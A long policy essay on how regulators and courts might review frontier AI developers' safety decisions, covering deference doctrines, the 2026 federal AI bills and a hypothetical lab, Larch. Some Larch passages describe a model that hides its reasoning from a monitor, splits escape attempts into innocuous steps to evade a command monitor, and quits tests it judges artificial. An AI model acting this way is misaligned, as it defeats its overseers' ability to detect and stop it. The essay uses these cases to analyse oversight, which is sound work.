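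The Center for Progressive Reform's *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* points out that the change concerns an agency's legal authority and does not alter the test for whether its policies are reasonable. *Dodging Chevron's Redux* (Bolinder 2026) insists that a court must establish that the agency acted within its powers before it applies State Farm. The same division could be useful for AI. If a law allowed only "acceptable" risk, the reviewer would decide what that word permits, so Larch could not choose its own 2 percent limit. The reviewer could defer, at most, on whether the developer's evidence met the limit.

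In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), by contrast, the Supreme Court held that courts should defer substantially to agencies on the scope and detail of environmental reports. The Surface Transportation Board had to study the environmental effects of a planned 88-mile railway before approving it to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah, and it produced a report of more than 3,600 pages. An appeals court found that the report did not properly examine the extra drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed, adding that a gap in a report need not undo an approval unless filling the gap might have changed the agency's decision.

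The environmental statute in that case requires agencies to study harm but not to avoid it. If a law only required developers to write a safety case, reviewers would likely act similarly, judging whether the document was reasonable without addressing the risk itself.

### How often agencies win

The law professor Richard Pierce summarised ten statistical studies in *What Do the Studies of Judicial Review of Agency Actions Mean* (2011) and found that courts upheld about two-thirds of the agency actions they reviewed, whichever standard they invoked. In *An Empirical Study of Judicial Review of Agency Interpretations of Agency Rules* (2011), Pierce and Weiss restate the ranges from that survey and add their own count of 219 lower-court cases.

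*Chevron in the Circuit Courts* (Barnett and Walker, 2017), the largest study of the federal appeals courts under *Chevron*, found much bigger differences. It examined 1,558 agency readings of statutes from 2003 to 2013. The table compares the two groups of results.

| Standard | What the court asks | Upheld, from Pierce and Weiss | Upheld, from Barnett and Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Auer* | Is the agency's reading of its own rule plainly wrong? | 76% (lower courts), 91% (Supreme Court) | not studied |
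| *Chevron* | Is the agency's reading of an unclear statute permissible? | 64–81% | 77.4% |
| *Universal Camera* | Does substantial evidence support the agency's findings? | 64–71% | not studied |
| State Farm | Did the agency consider what mattered and explain itself? | 64% | not studied |
| *Skidmore* | How persuasive is the agency's reading? | 55–71% | 56.0% |
| *De novo* | What does the court itself think? | no range given | 38.5% |

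The older ranges are approximate. Barnett and Walker cite a study of Supreme Court decisions in which agencies won 73.5 percent of cases under *Skidmore*, slightly above the top of the range in the table, and 66 percent even under *de novo* review.

The appeals courts' figures may overstate how much deference matters, because judges had some choice about when to defer. Under *Chevron*, a judge first asked whether the statute was clear and deferred only if it was not. Agencies won 39 percent of the cases that ended at this first step, almost the same as under *de novo* review, and 93.8 percent of those that reached the second step. A judge who disliked the agency's reading could reject it by calling the statute clear. Some of the gap in win rates between the standards may therefore reflect judges choosing a standard to suit the result they wanted.

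Stiglitz (2026), in *Deference Realities*, avoided this problem by comparing periods instead of cases. He used language models to classify about 25,000 appeals court decisions on agencies' interpretations of statutes. Agencies won about 60 percent of these cases before 1937, when courts mostly decided such questions for themselves, and about the same share both in the more deferential decades that followed and under *Chevron*. In nearly all his comparisons of the years around 1984, he could rule out a change of five percentage points or more in agencies' win rate in the appeals courts. His study covers only the interpretation of statutes, so it does not show whether *State Farm*'s test affects decisions about policy.

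### Why similar rates have several readings

The simplest reading is that the wording of a standard of review makes little difference. A federal judge is a generalist who works with a few law clerks, most of them recent graduates. Stiglitz suggests that judges mostly side with the agency because checking everything would take too long, but find a way around any standard when they care about the result. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote "Whew!" on the draft of the *Chevron* opinion, perhaps from relief that he would not have to keep studying a complicated case. Stiglitz has not established this explanation, but he proposes testing it on two sudden increases in the courts' capacity: the first law clerks for appeals judges in 1930, and an increase of about 35 percent in appeals judgeships in 1978.

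Alternatively, the standard may matter and agencies may adapt to it. Stiglitz models an agency that chooses how boldly to read a statute, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each judge accepts readings up to a certain boldness. The agency wants a bold reading but gains nothing if it loses. If the judges' limits are spread evenly along the scale, the agency's best choice is 0.5, and it wins half its cases.

Suppose deference now leads every judge to accept readings 0.2 bolder than before. An agency that changed nothing would win 70 percent of its cases, but its best choice is now a reading of 0.6, at which it wins 60 percent. Because the agency chooses a bolder reading, its win rate rises by 10 percentage points instead of 20. Noise in the data could easily hide a rise of that size.

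Some evidence suggests that agencies think this way. A survey described in Law & Liberty's *Do Judicial Deference Doctrines Actually Matter* found that 128 officials who draft rules often considered *Chevron* and expected a rule to survive more easily under it. But Stiglitz found little change even soon after courts became more deferential, before agencies had much time to adapt.

An agency's win rate also depends on which cases reach court. If deference makes an agency hard to beat, opponents may sue only when its position is unusually weak, which brings its win rate back down. Stiglitz thinks this effect is smaller for agencies than in private disputes, where most people settle. He cites an internal audit by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which found that 80 percent of its rules ended up in court.

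The adaptation reading should worry an AI regulator most. If developers bring riskier decisions to a lenient reviewer, that reviewer could approve the same share as a strict one while allowing much more danger. To detect this, a regulator would need to compare the decisions themselves, for example by tracking developers' safety margins from year to year.

### The case for deferring to AI developers

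People who would leave these decisions largely to developers argue first that developers know their models better than outsiders do. The engineers who trained a model have watched it at every stage, hold the logs, and know which test results to distrust. METR learned of methodological problems in one of Anthropic's experiments only because Anthropic disclosed them. An outsider who spends a few weeks on a model may mistake harmless odd behaviour for a danger, or miss a danger that staff would recognise at once.

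Governments also lack experts, as CAISI's troubles suggest. On this view, officials who can't follow a technical argument will either approve everything or refuse whatever sounds alarming. A mistaken refusal can keep tools from people who defend computer systems, as OpenAI argued when the government delayed GPT-5.6.

Another argument against requiring official approval is that whoever creates a risk should answer for it. If an official approves a run, the company can point to the approval after an accident, and its staff may stop looking for problems that the official did not raise. British nuclear law requires official approval for some decisions but keeps the operator responsible. For example, EDF needed ONR's consent to restart the reactors at Hunterston B but remained responsible for the plant.

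Finally, officials could abuse a veto, for example to punish a company that had criticised the president or to help a competitor. The Fable order raised that suspicion because the government was in court with Anthropic at the time. A deferential standard offers some protection, because officials who must accept any reasonable decision have to find a real fault before refusing one. This is perhaps the best argument for deference, since it would hold even if the government hired excellent engineers. But published reasons and a right of appeal would offer similar protection without making reviewers accept a decision they think is wrong.

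### The case against

A developer that knows its system well is still under pressure to use it. OpenAI has said that its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and under its current policy Anthropic takes its lead over competitors into account. The harm a developer risks would also fall mostly on other people. Suppose that resuming a run is worth $500 million to a company and carries a 2 percent chance of causing $50 billion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, so the public would be better off if the run stayed paused. But if the company would go bankrupt after paying $10 billion, its own expected loss is only $200 million, so even a perfectly informed and honest developer could find it profitable to resume.

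Also, when a developer submits a safety case privately to an official, nobody has the job of attacking it. In State Farm, insurers with money at stake paid lawyers to search the file, and the absence of any discussion of airbags became central to the case. Stiglitz notes that judges can't investigate for themselves, so they rely on the two sides to bring them the relevant information. The official reviewing a safety case must look for its flaws or appoint someone else to do so, and an official who has also promised to defer has little reason to try hard.

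### Whether the courts' reasons apply to companies

Courts defer to agencies for several reasons, not all of which apply to developers. Expertise, which Pierce and Weiss consider a strong reason, does apply, at least in part. But it justifies deference only if the experts' judgement informed the decision. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *When is Expertise Based Deference Warranted* (2025) includes questions about whether an agency consulted its experts, whether it had scientific grounds for departing from their advice, and whether it documented its process. The questions were written for a dispute over the EPA's climate policy, but they also apply to developers. For example, OpenAI's leadership can reject its Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. If it did, a reviewer would have no reason to treat the resulting decision as the experts' judgement.

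Another reason for courts to defer is that a federal agency can apply one rule across the country, while regional courts might each read it differently. Uniformity is a reason against deferring to AI developers, because deferring to every company would give each one its own safety standard.

Democratic authority is the reason for deference that most clearly doesn't apply to developers. Congress told NHTSA to decide how safe cars should be, and the agency answers to an elected president. It also had to publish its proposal and consider the public's comments. No legislature has asked a developer to decide how much risk the public should bear, and a developer can decide in private.

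Courts do defer to companies in one setting, when shareholders sue directors over a business decision. Under the business judgment rule, judges seldom second-guess a decision that was honest and informed. But shareholders elect the directors and share in the profits when a risk succeeds. When a product injures a stranger who sues for negligence, the jury decides for itself whether the maker took reasonable care. People harmed by an escaped model would usually be in the stranger's position.

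Deference can also encourage vague rules. The legal scholar John Manning argued that if courts accept an agency's reading of its own rules, the agency gains by writing them loosely and deciding later what they mean. Pierce and Weiss discuss this objection but still favour deference. The objection is stronger for a developer's safety framework, because a company can rewrite it without consulting the public. A reviewer should therefore be slow to accept a developer's account of what its own promises meant. A legislature could settle this by writing the standard of review into the law, and the federal bills of 2026 were a chance to do so.

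### Larch's restart under State Farm

Suppose Larch's safety policy allows two kinds of monitor, one that reads the model's written reasoning and one that reads the commands it runs. Larch tested both in the spring, found that both worked, and installed the reasoning monitor because it was cheaper. The model has since begun to write out less of its reasoning. Larch admits this in its decision to resume the RL run, but it concludes that a better reasoning monitor is not worth the four months it would take to build, and it does not mention the command monitor.

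A reviewer asking State Farm's questions would need only the policy, the spring test results and the decision to find this flaw. Like NHTSA, Larch found that one permitted device worked badly and gave up the protection without considering the other. Larch could not fix this with reasons its lawyers thought of at the hearing. It would have to consider the command monitor and write a new decision, although it could still resume without the monitor if it gave a sound reason. The default rule would determine whether the run stayed paused in the meantime.

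Suppose Larch installs the command monitor. Staff plant 200 escape attempts, and the monitor catches 188, or 94 percent. Larch expects it to do as well against the model's own attempts, because staff copied the method of the real escape and varied it in many ways. But the model has learned to split an escape into small steps that each look harmless, and the monitor would catch only 70 percent of those attempts. Using the other figures from Larch's original case, the chance of an unnoticed escape is 30 × 0.30 × 0.0075, or 6.75 percent, which is more than three times Larch's limit.

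A reviewer applying State Farm would probably let this decision stand. Larch considered the issue, and its explanation fits all the evidence in the file. White left NHTSA to judge whether the drivers in the seat belt surveys resembled other drivers, and whether attempts planted by staff resemble the model's own is a similar question. Baltimore Gas would also favour Larch, provided Larch had disclosed its uncertainty. To find the flaw, the reviewer would have to run the current model against the monitor and look for attempts that Larch's staff had not imagined. It would also need a standard of review that let it act on what it found.

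## The federal bills of 2026: who must prove what, and who can stop a model

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had made three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI, none of which had passed. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up testing of advanced models and let the government block a dangerous one, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). They differ on who tests the models and what a developer must show. OpenAI and Anthropic had also made proposals, which generally leave the government less room to block a model.

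The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose a regulator puts the chance that a model is dangerous at 20 percent, and the law tolerates 1 percent. If the developer has to show that the model is safe enough, the model is blocked. If the government has to show that the model is more likely than not dangerous, the usual standard in American civil cases, the model goes on sale. The two rules would give opposite results for every model with a chance of danger between 1 and 50 percent.

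### The three bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act, the oldest of the three, began as part of a discussion draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part on frontier oversight as a separate bill (*Congress moves at tech pace*). The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and later modifications count towards the total (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026).

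The July version of the bill would have blocked state rules on audits and incident reporting, but Trahan's November revision would let state laws stand if they are more protective, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. The act would create a licensing system. In September, Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) argued that Congress had let social media companies regulate themselves and should not repeat that mistake with AI. He wanted a law putting independent monitors inside every AI company.

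The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released its text on 2 December (Targeted News Service). Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three. The table draws mainly on their comparison.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Internal deployment and release | Release | Development and deployment, in the July bill's official summary |
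| Who tests | Government evaluators inside the company | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| What a developer must satisfy | Safety standards set by the government | The regulator, which must approve the release | In July's version, a general duty to control catastrophic risk; no binding federal standards |
| Who can stop a model | The commerce secretary | The regulator, by withholding approval | The government, if the model is dangerous |

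None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and dozens of other organisations had asked for this in a September letter to Senate leaders (ARI, 2026). They also wanted the government, not AI companies, to set binding safety standards, which SAFE would require but FRONTIER would not.

Hashim and colleagues do not mention a review before training runs in any of the three bills. SAFE comes closest to requiring one, because it would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, or how much computing power and other resources the company puts into developing them. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. But under a limit on speed, OpenAI would not necessarily have had to prove that its sandbox was secure before restarting training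 in August.

Most of SAFE's measures would also wait 18 months to take effect, though the commerce secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, the delayed measures would begin in September 2028. Anthropic would finish training about 13 more models in between at its recent pace of about one every six weeks. A regulator needs time to hire staff and write standards. But Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks AI systems might be able to improve themselves without human help as early as 2027, so SAFE's limits could take effect after the self-improvement they are meant to slow has begun.

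### Government testers or private ones

Of the three bills, only SAFE would have government employees do the testing. Supporters of private testing think competition would make testing better. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, praised the July version of FRONTIER for licensing rival organisations to judge whether a developer has adequately reduced catastrophic risk. These organisations could refine their methods without waiting for Congress to change the law. The government could revoke the licence of an organisation whose judgements did not hold up in practice, but that penalty would help only after a bad judgement had come to light, possibly because a model had done harm.

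Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, thinks private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that there are only about five frontier developers. It suggests that with so few, government testing could be faster and more independent than an industry of private assessors built from scratch.

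The cost of full reviews would be manageable, though hiring enough qualified people would be harder. An earlier section estimated that fully reviewing one developer's risk report within six weeks would take about 21 people. Reviewing five developers would take 105, at a cost of about $26 million a year. That is more than twice CAISI's regular budget, but far less than CAISI's advocates already want it to receive.

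Test results must have consequences, whoever does the testing. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology warns that outside testers can't change how companies behave without other tools, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). The power to block a model is one such tool, but its value depends on when the regulator may use it.

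### What happens when nobody has decided

Under MONITOR, a developer needs approval before it can release a model. Until an official decides, the model stays off the market, unless the law treats silence as consent. The developer also bears the burden of proof because it is the one seeking approval.

SAFE divides the burden of proof between the developer and the government. The developer has to show that it meets the government's standards before it goes ahead. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Maloy as saying that companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework". But the release reserves the emergency power for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", so the government would have to establish the danger first. FRONTIER has no binding standards that the regulator could accuse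 a developer of breaking, which would probably push the regulator towards proving danger as well. Fathom asked for powers to make companies fix weaknesses early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

Unless the new law set out a different route, a developer could normally challenge a refusal under the Administrative Procedure Act. Courts defer to regulators on questions of fact, so a regulator that refused a release over well-explained doubts would have a good chance of winning.

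Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced another bill, the American AI Security Act, on 10 November. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to covered models before release, and information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days to finish its review and could extend that by another 30. A developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model, but could release it without waiting if the government missed the deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

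Under such a default, whether a model can be released before its review is finished depends partly on the reviewer's staffing. A review as deep as the DeepMind one, with a second round, takes about 156 working days of staff time for each kind of threat. If cyberattacks and weapons count as two kinds, the NSA would need about 15 people to finish reviewing one model in 30 days, and 45 if three developers filed in the same month. With only 15, it could finish one review and leave the other two developers free to release, or extend all three reviews and still run out of time on one.

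The default also gives a developer a reason to answer questions slowly. Congress could remove that reason by pausing the review period while the NSA waits for information.

A deadline, however, protects developers from an agency that is slow, badly funded or hostile to a particular company. Without one, officials can block a model indefinitely without ever having to defend a refusal. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a bill at the other extreme. It would require companies to suspend work on advanced AI until regulators had set safety requirements, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. A delay by the regulator would therefore stop every developer, however safe its models were. The bill would also ban superintelligence permanently.

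### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI published its proposal for federal regulation in June, the same month it objected to the government's staggered release of GPT-5.6. Under the proposal, private assessors would evaluate frontier models, with a role for CAISI. The Institute for Security and Technology commented that the requirement would bind only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity", so the agency would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. This suggests that developers could release a model if CAISI did not get to it in time, because if they had to wait, a staff shortage would make the requirement more burdensome rather than weaker.

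Letting the developer proceed by default would address OpenAI's complaint about GPT-5.6, because a slow agency could no longer keep a useful model from users.

The blueprint also relies on holding developers liable for severe harms, with no blanket exemption for those that had followed the rules. The institute thinks the other obligations would have no consequences without liability, but OpenAI stated it as a single principle and left the details open. Liability could make a developer more careful, though it adds little once the possible damage exceeds what the company could pay. OpenAI has since backed the FRONTIER Act.

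### Anthropic's leaked draft

On 16 October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. The bill would require developers to test their models, publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Anthropic based the draft on a framework that covers developers of very large models only if their yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

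Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically review each developer. Developers could pay them, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the evaluators could certify themselves and that Commerce could never set standards for them. LawAI's Charlie Bullock expects evaluators to compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. The fee rule would not solve this, because a developer that disliked one evaluator's report could hire another for the next review.

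#### When the government could act

Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model's release or use only to prevent a foreseeable and imminent disaster. The disaster would have to cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. No other federal agency could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use.

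The damage threshold matches the one the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case chose, so it is not obviously too high as a definition of severe harm. The word "imminent" is a greater obstacle. Baker Botts observes that none of the incidents AI developers have recently disclosed caused over $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. A model could pose an imminent risk of such harm without having caused any, but Commerce would have no earlier disaster to cite as evidence before the judge.

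The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. Earlier sections treated a fresh decision as the most demanding kind of review, but here the demands would fall on the government. The judge would examine afresh the government's reasons for stopping a model, but would examine the developer's reasons for releasing it only if Commerce sued. At Hunterston B, EDF had to satisfy a sceptical expert before it could restart a reactor, whereas under Anthropic's draft Commerce would have to satisfy a judge, who probably knows much less about AI than it does, before it could stop a model.

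Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June after Commerce gave it 90 minutes to comply with an order based on verbal evidence. Under the draft, Commerce would presumably have had to present its evidence to a judge and show an imminent risk of enormous harm. If Anthropic was right that weaker models could do the same things, Commerce would have lost and customers would have kept the model. But if Amazon had found something worse, the model would have stayed on sale while Commerce prepared its case. Judges can issue emergency orders within days, but only if the agency already has convincing evidence.

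#### Critics of the draft and Anthropic's replies

Hashim argues that the draft would make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. It would override several state laws, including California's SB 53, and bar state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. A court presumably could not grant a request like the one Florida's attorney general made against OpenAI, at least on those grounds. Only Congress could strengthen the system, because most state rules would be gone and Commerce could not define what counts as safe.

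Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, noted that the draft directs the judge to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm from leaving the model available. Anthropic's defenders could answer that the judge would already have found an imminent risk of disaster before weighing those harms. That is a fair reply for an extreme case, but naming both harms would be safer, since a judge might otherwise give too much weight to the only one mentioned.

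Anthropic has good reason to want a court involved. The Pentagon banned the company in February, and four months later the government took Anthropic's most advanced models off the market. thezvi, whom Hashim quotes, thought this had made Anthropic worry more that officials would enforce rules against it than that they would be unable to enforce rules against everyone. A judge would protect against an official with a grudge, but so would a right to appeal a refusal, which would leave the burden of proof with the developer.

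Anthropic's spokesperson told Reuters that the draft would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments of the most powerful models". After the leak, Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said the wording on state laws was not precise enough and Anthropic would revise it. He also suggested later proposals would address some other criticisms. Bullock called the draft "pretty reasonable" and better than what other developers had offered, though weaker than FRONTIER. Even Hashim preferred its provisions on company security, escapes from containment and automated AI research to those in FRONTIER.

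### Amodei's outline of 30 November

Six weeks after the leak, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline that goes considerably further. He called for mandatory risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or deploys it internally, a stage the three bills largely leave out. Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block those it judged unsafe. Evaluators would work inside the companies with access close to an employee's, and developers would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further (Common Dreams).

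The outline also includes a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successors. At Anthropic's recent pace, one or two more models would finish training during that time. The wait would slow development even without a review, but it would also make a review much easier to staff, since a review that takes 21 people six weeks could be done by about 15 people in 60 days or ten people in 90. Reviewers would still need the power to extend the wait if they found a problem on the last day.

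Amodei wants to slow AI development so that safety work can keep up with AI's capabilities. He opposes stopping altogether, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who supports Sanders' bill, answered that AI too powerful for humans to control should be illegal. Other critics told Common Dreams that Amodei's proposal would not prevent the most dangerous advances.

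The outline is less specific than the October draft, and its effect would depend on wording that has not been written yet. "Authority to block models deemed unsafe" could mean that an official blocks a model and the developer can appeal, or that an official must ask a judge to block it, as in the October draft. The two arrangements would divide the burden of proof very differently.

### Larch's model at the deadline

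Suppose Larch has finished its training run and wants to sell the model. Evaluators tested whether the model could carry out a cyberattack on a power company's network from start to finish, and it failed all 40 tests. But in 12 of them, the model wrote in its reasoning that the network looked artificial, and it gave up early. Excluding those 12 leaves 28 failures, so by the rule of thumb used for Larch's sandbox, the 95 percent upper bound on the model's success rate is 3/28, or about 11 percent. The evaluators could build a more realistic network in three weeks, but the deadline is tomorrow.

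Under MONITOR's approval requirement, Larch would have to wait unless the regulator approved the model despite the doubts. The missing test would count against Larch. If the regulator refused and Larch sued, the 12 doubtful tests would probably be enough for a judge to find the refusal reasonable.

Under the American AI Security Act, the evaluators would work for the NSA, and the result would depend on which deadline was about to pass. If it was the first deadline, the NSA could extend the review and run the new test. If it was the second and the NSA said its review was incomplete, Larch could release the model. The NSA might prevent the release by declaring the review complete and recommending the new test as a condition, so officials could have more power if they called unfinished work complete than if they admitted it was unfinished. Larch would object that a review that recommends more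 testing is not complete, and a judge might have to settle the dispute.

Anthropic's draft would most likely let Larch go ahead. An evaluator must report an "imminent enumerated risk" to Commerce within 72 hours of completing an assessment, but a suspicion about 12 tests would probably not qualify. If Commerce learned of the doubts anyway, it would have to ask a judge to stop the model. Larch's lawyers could reply that the model had not succeeded in any of its 40 tests, and the realistic test that might prove them wrong would still be three weeks away.

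Under SAFE, whether Larch passed would depend on how the government wrote its standards. Larch would fail a standard requiring evidence of a success rate below 5 percent, but with the same results it would pass one requiring only that the model not succeed in the government's tests.

None of these rules would necessarily make anyone compare the cost of waiting three more weeks with the damage that waiting might prevent. Suppose the delay costs Larch $5 million a day, or $105 million in total. If there is a 5 percent chance that the model can carry out the attack and that someone would use it to cause $10 billion in damage, the expected damage from releasing it now is $500 million. Waiting would be worthwhile if the new test had a good chance of revealing the danger. If the chance of such an attack were 0.5 percent, the expected damage would be $50 million and the delay would be hard to justify.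 The evaluators' 40 tests can't distinguish between these two probabilities, so the outcome would depend largely on the burden of proof and the default rule.

### Prospects in the new Congress

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Bills that have not passed by then lapse, so the sponsors of FRONTIER and MONITOR will have to introduce them again. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, which will require at least four Republicans.

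President Trump is a bigger obstacle. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that he has resisted measures he thinks could hold back the industry. If he vetoed a bill, overriding the veto would take two-thirds of each house. With everyone voting, Democrats would need 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, thinks the votes are "not quite there yet" and expects California to act before Congress.

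Some Republicans support parts of these proposals. Maloy is a sponsor of SAFE, and Brett Guthrie said in October, when he chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, that he supported a "kill switch" for models that go rogue (Hashim and Irwin 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). An emergency power may therefore be easier to pass than an approval requirement. It would let the government act once it could show a danger, but it would not make a developer like Larch run the missing test first.

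## Why review turns into ratification, and what prevents it

Some of the reviews in earlier sections changed what an operator did, while others only approved it. The table compares them on the six questions from the first section, though its entries simplify long histories.

| Case | Could the reviewer see the evidence? | Could it understand it? | Standard | Burden of proof | Could it stop the activity in time? | On whom did it depend? |
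|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August 2026 restart | Yes, as an insider | Yes | The company's own, with no reported pass mark | On nobody outside | Yes | The company that wanted the run |
| Outside review of DeepMind's case | Public papers only | Yes | The reviewers' own | DeepMind | No | DeepMind's willingness to publish |
| METR at Anthropic | Much internal material | Yes | METR's view of the risk | Blurred, as METR filled gaps itself | No | Anthropic, for access |
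| US review of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 | Finished models | The testers could, but others decided | None published | The developers | Yes | The White House |
| EU AI Office | Reports, and models on demand | In part, with few staff | The Act and the Code, which developers partly fill in | Split | Mostly after release | The Commission |
| Hunterston B | EDF's files and independent forecasts | Yes | Published principles | EDF | Yes | Fees that EDF had to pay |
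| Nimrod | Yes, but nobody read it closely | Hardly | Was the process complete? | On nobody, in practice | The aircraft were already flying | A ministry cutting costs |
| Boeing 737 MAX | An outdated picture of MCAS | Few staff could | Compliance with the rules | Boeing | Yes, before approval | Boeing's own employees |
| Courts reviewing agencies | The agency's file | As generalists | Was it reasonable? | The challenger | Often late | Neither side |

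The operator supplied much of the evidence in every case, even at Hunterston, where EDF found the error in its own earthquake model. The cases differ more in what happened when evidence was missing. At Hunterston, ONR waited for the evidence while the reactor stayed shut. METR could press Anthropic for answers and publish its doubts, but the model was already in use. The Nimrod's reviewers did not notice that evidence was missing.

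No single column explains the results. The FAA had a hold point and Boeing had to show that its aircraft complied, yet the agency approved a dangerous design because it didn't know how MCAS had changed. METR had the knowledge but couldn't delay anything. The US government could impose a delay in June 2026, but it had no published standard for doing so. State Farm shows that even a deferential reviewer can overturn a decision if the flaw is visible in the file and someone has a reason to look for it.

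### A simple model of review

A review works only if the reviewer sees the flaw, has a standard that allows it to act, and acts in time, so it helps to multiply the chances of all three. The table illustrates this with invented numbers, assuming 100 decisions, of which ten are unsound.

| Reviewer | Sees the flaw | Standard allows action | Acts in time | Unsound decisions stopped (of 10) | Sound decisions wrongly delayed (of 90) |
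|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Strong | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| Strong but slow | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 4.5 |

Even the strong reviewer lets through more than half of the unsound decisions. A government with a weak reviewer should start by raising whichever chance is lowest. Raising the chance of seeing a flaw from 0.2 to 0.4 would double the number of unsound decisions stopped, whereas making the reviewer always act in time would add only a quarter. But the chances affect each other, because thorough tests take time. As the last row shows, a reviewer can lose half the benefit of better tests by finishing them late.

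The strong reviewer stops about 3.5 more unsound decisions than the weak one and wrongly delays 3.6 more sound ones. If an average wrongful delay costs $105 million, as Larch's three-week delay did in the previous section, the strong reviewer pays for itself when an average unsound decision costs more than about $107 million, ignoring the reviewer's salaries. For the slow reviewer, the figure is about $280 million. A training run that could let a model loose on other people's systems might well exceed either figure, but a minor product update would not.

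The model also assumes that the number of unsound decisions stays at ten. A developer that expects close scrutiny may submit fewer of them, and the table would not include this benefit.

### How review drifts

#### Relying on the developer's evidence

Safety cases are a form of what Cary Coglianese and David Lazer called management-based regulation in 2003. The government makes companies analyse and plan for their own risks, but leaves the methods to them. This suits an industry where companies differ and officials can't easily measure the danger. Buhl and colleagues suggest that a regulator could use the safety case to judge whether a developer had done enough. The economist Lori Bennear found in 2007 that factories in American states with planning laws of this kind cut their toxic releases more than factories elsewhere, but that the advantage faded after about six years. Perhaps the cheap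 improvements ran out, or the planning became routine.

Management-based regulation also leaves companies in charge of much of the evidence. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) observe that AI developers largely control what outsiders test, who does the testing, who pays and what becomes public. Researchers who probe a model risk losing access to it or facing legal threats, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026).

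A developer can mislead a reviewer by reporting only its best results, even if they are all accurate. Before releasing Llama 4, Meta privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users vote for the better of two chatbots. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites simulations in which testing 20 variants raised the expected best score by about 50 points. The best score is partly luck, so a reviewer who saw only that score would overestimate the model's quality.

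The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from Gujarat, India. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied 473 industrial plants that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Independent measurements at plants under the usual system showed that 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just inside the limit. Audits often cost less than the measurements they were supposed to include, so some auditors probably never took the measurements.

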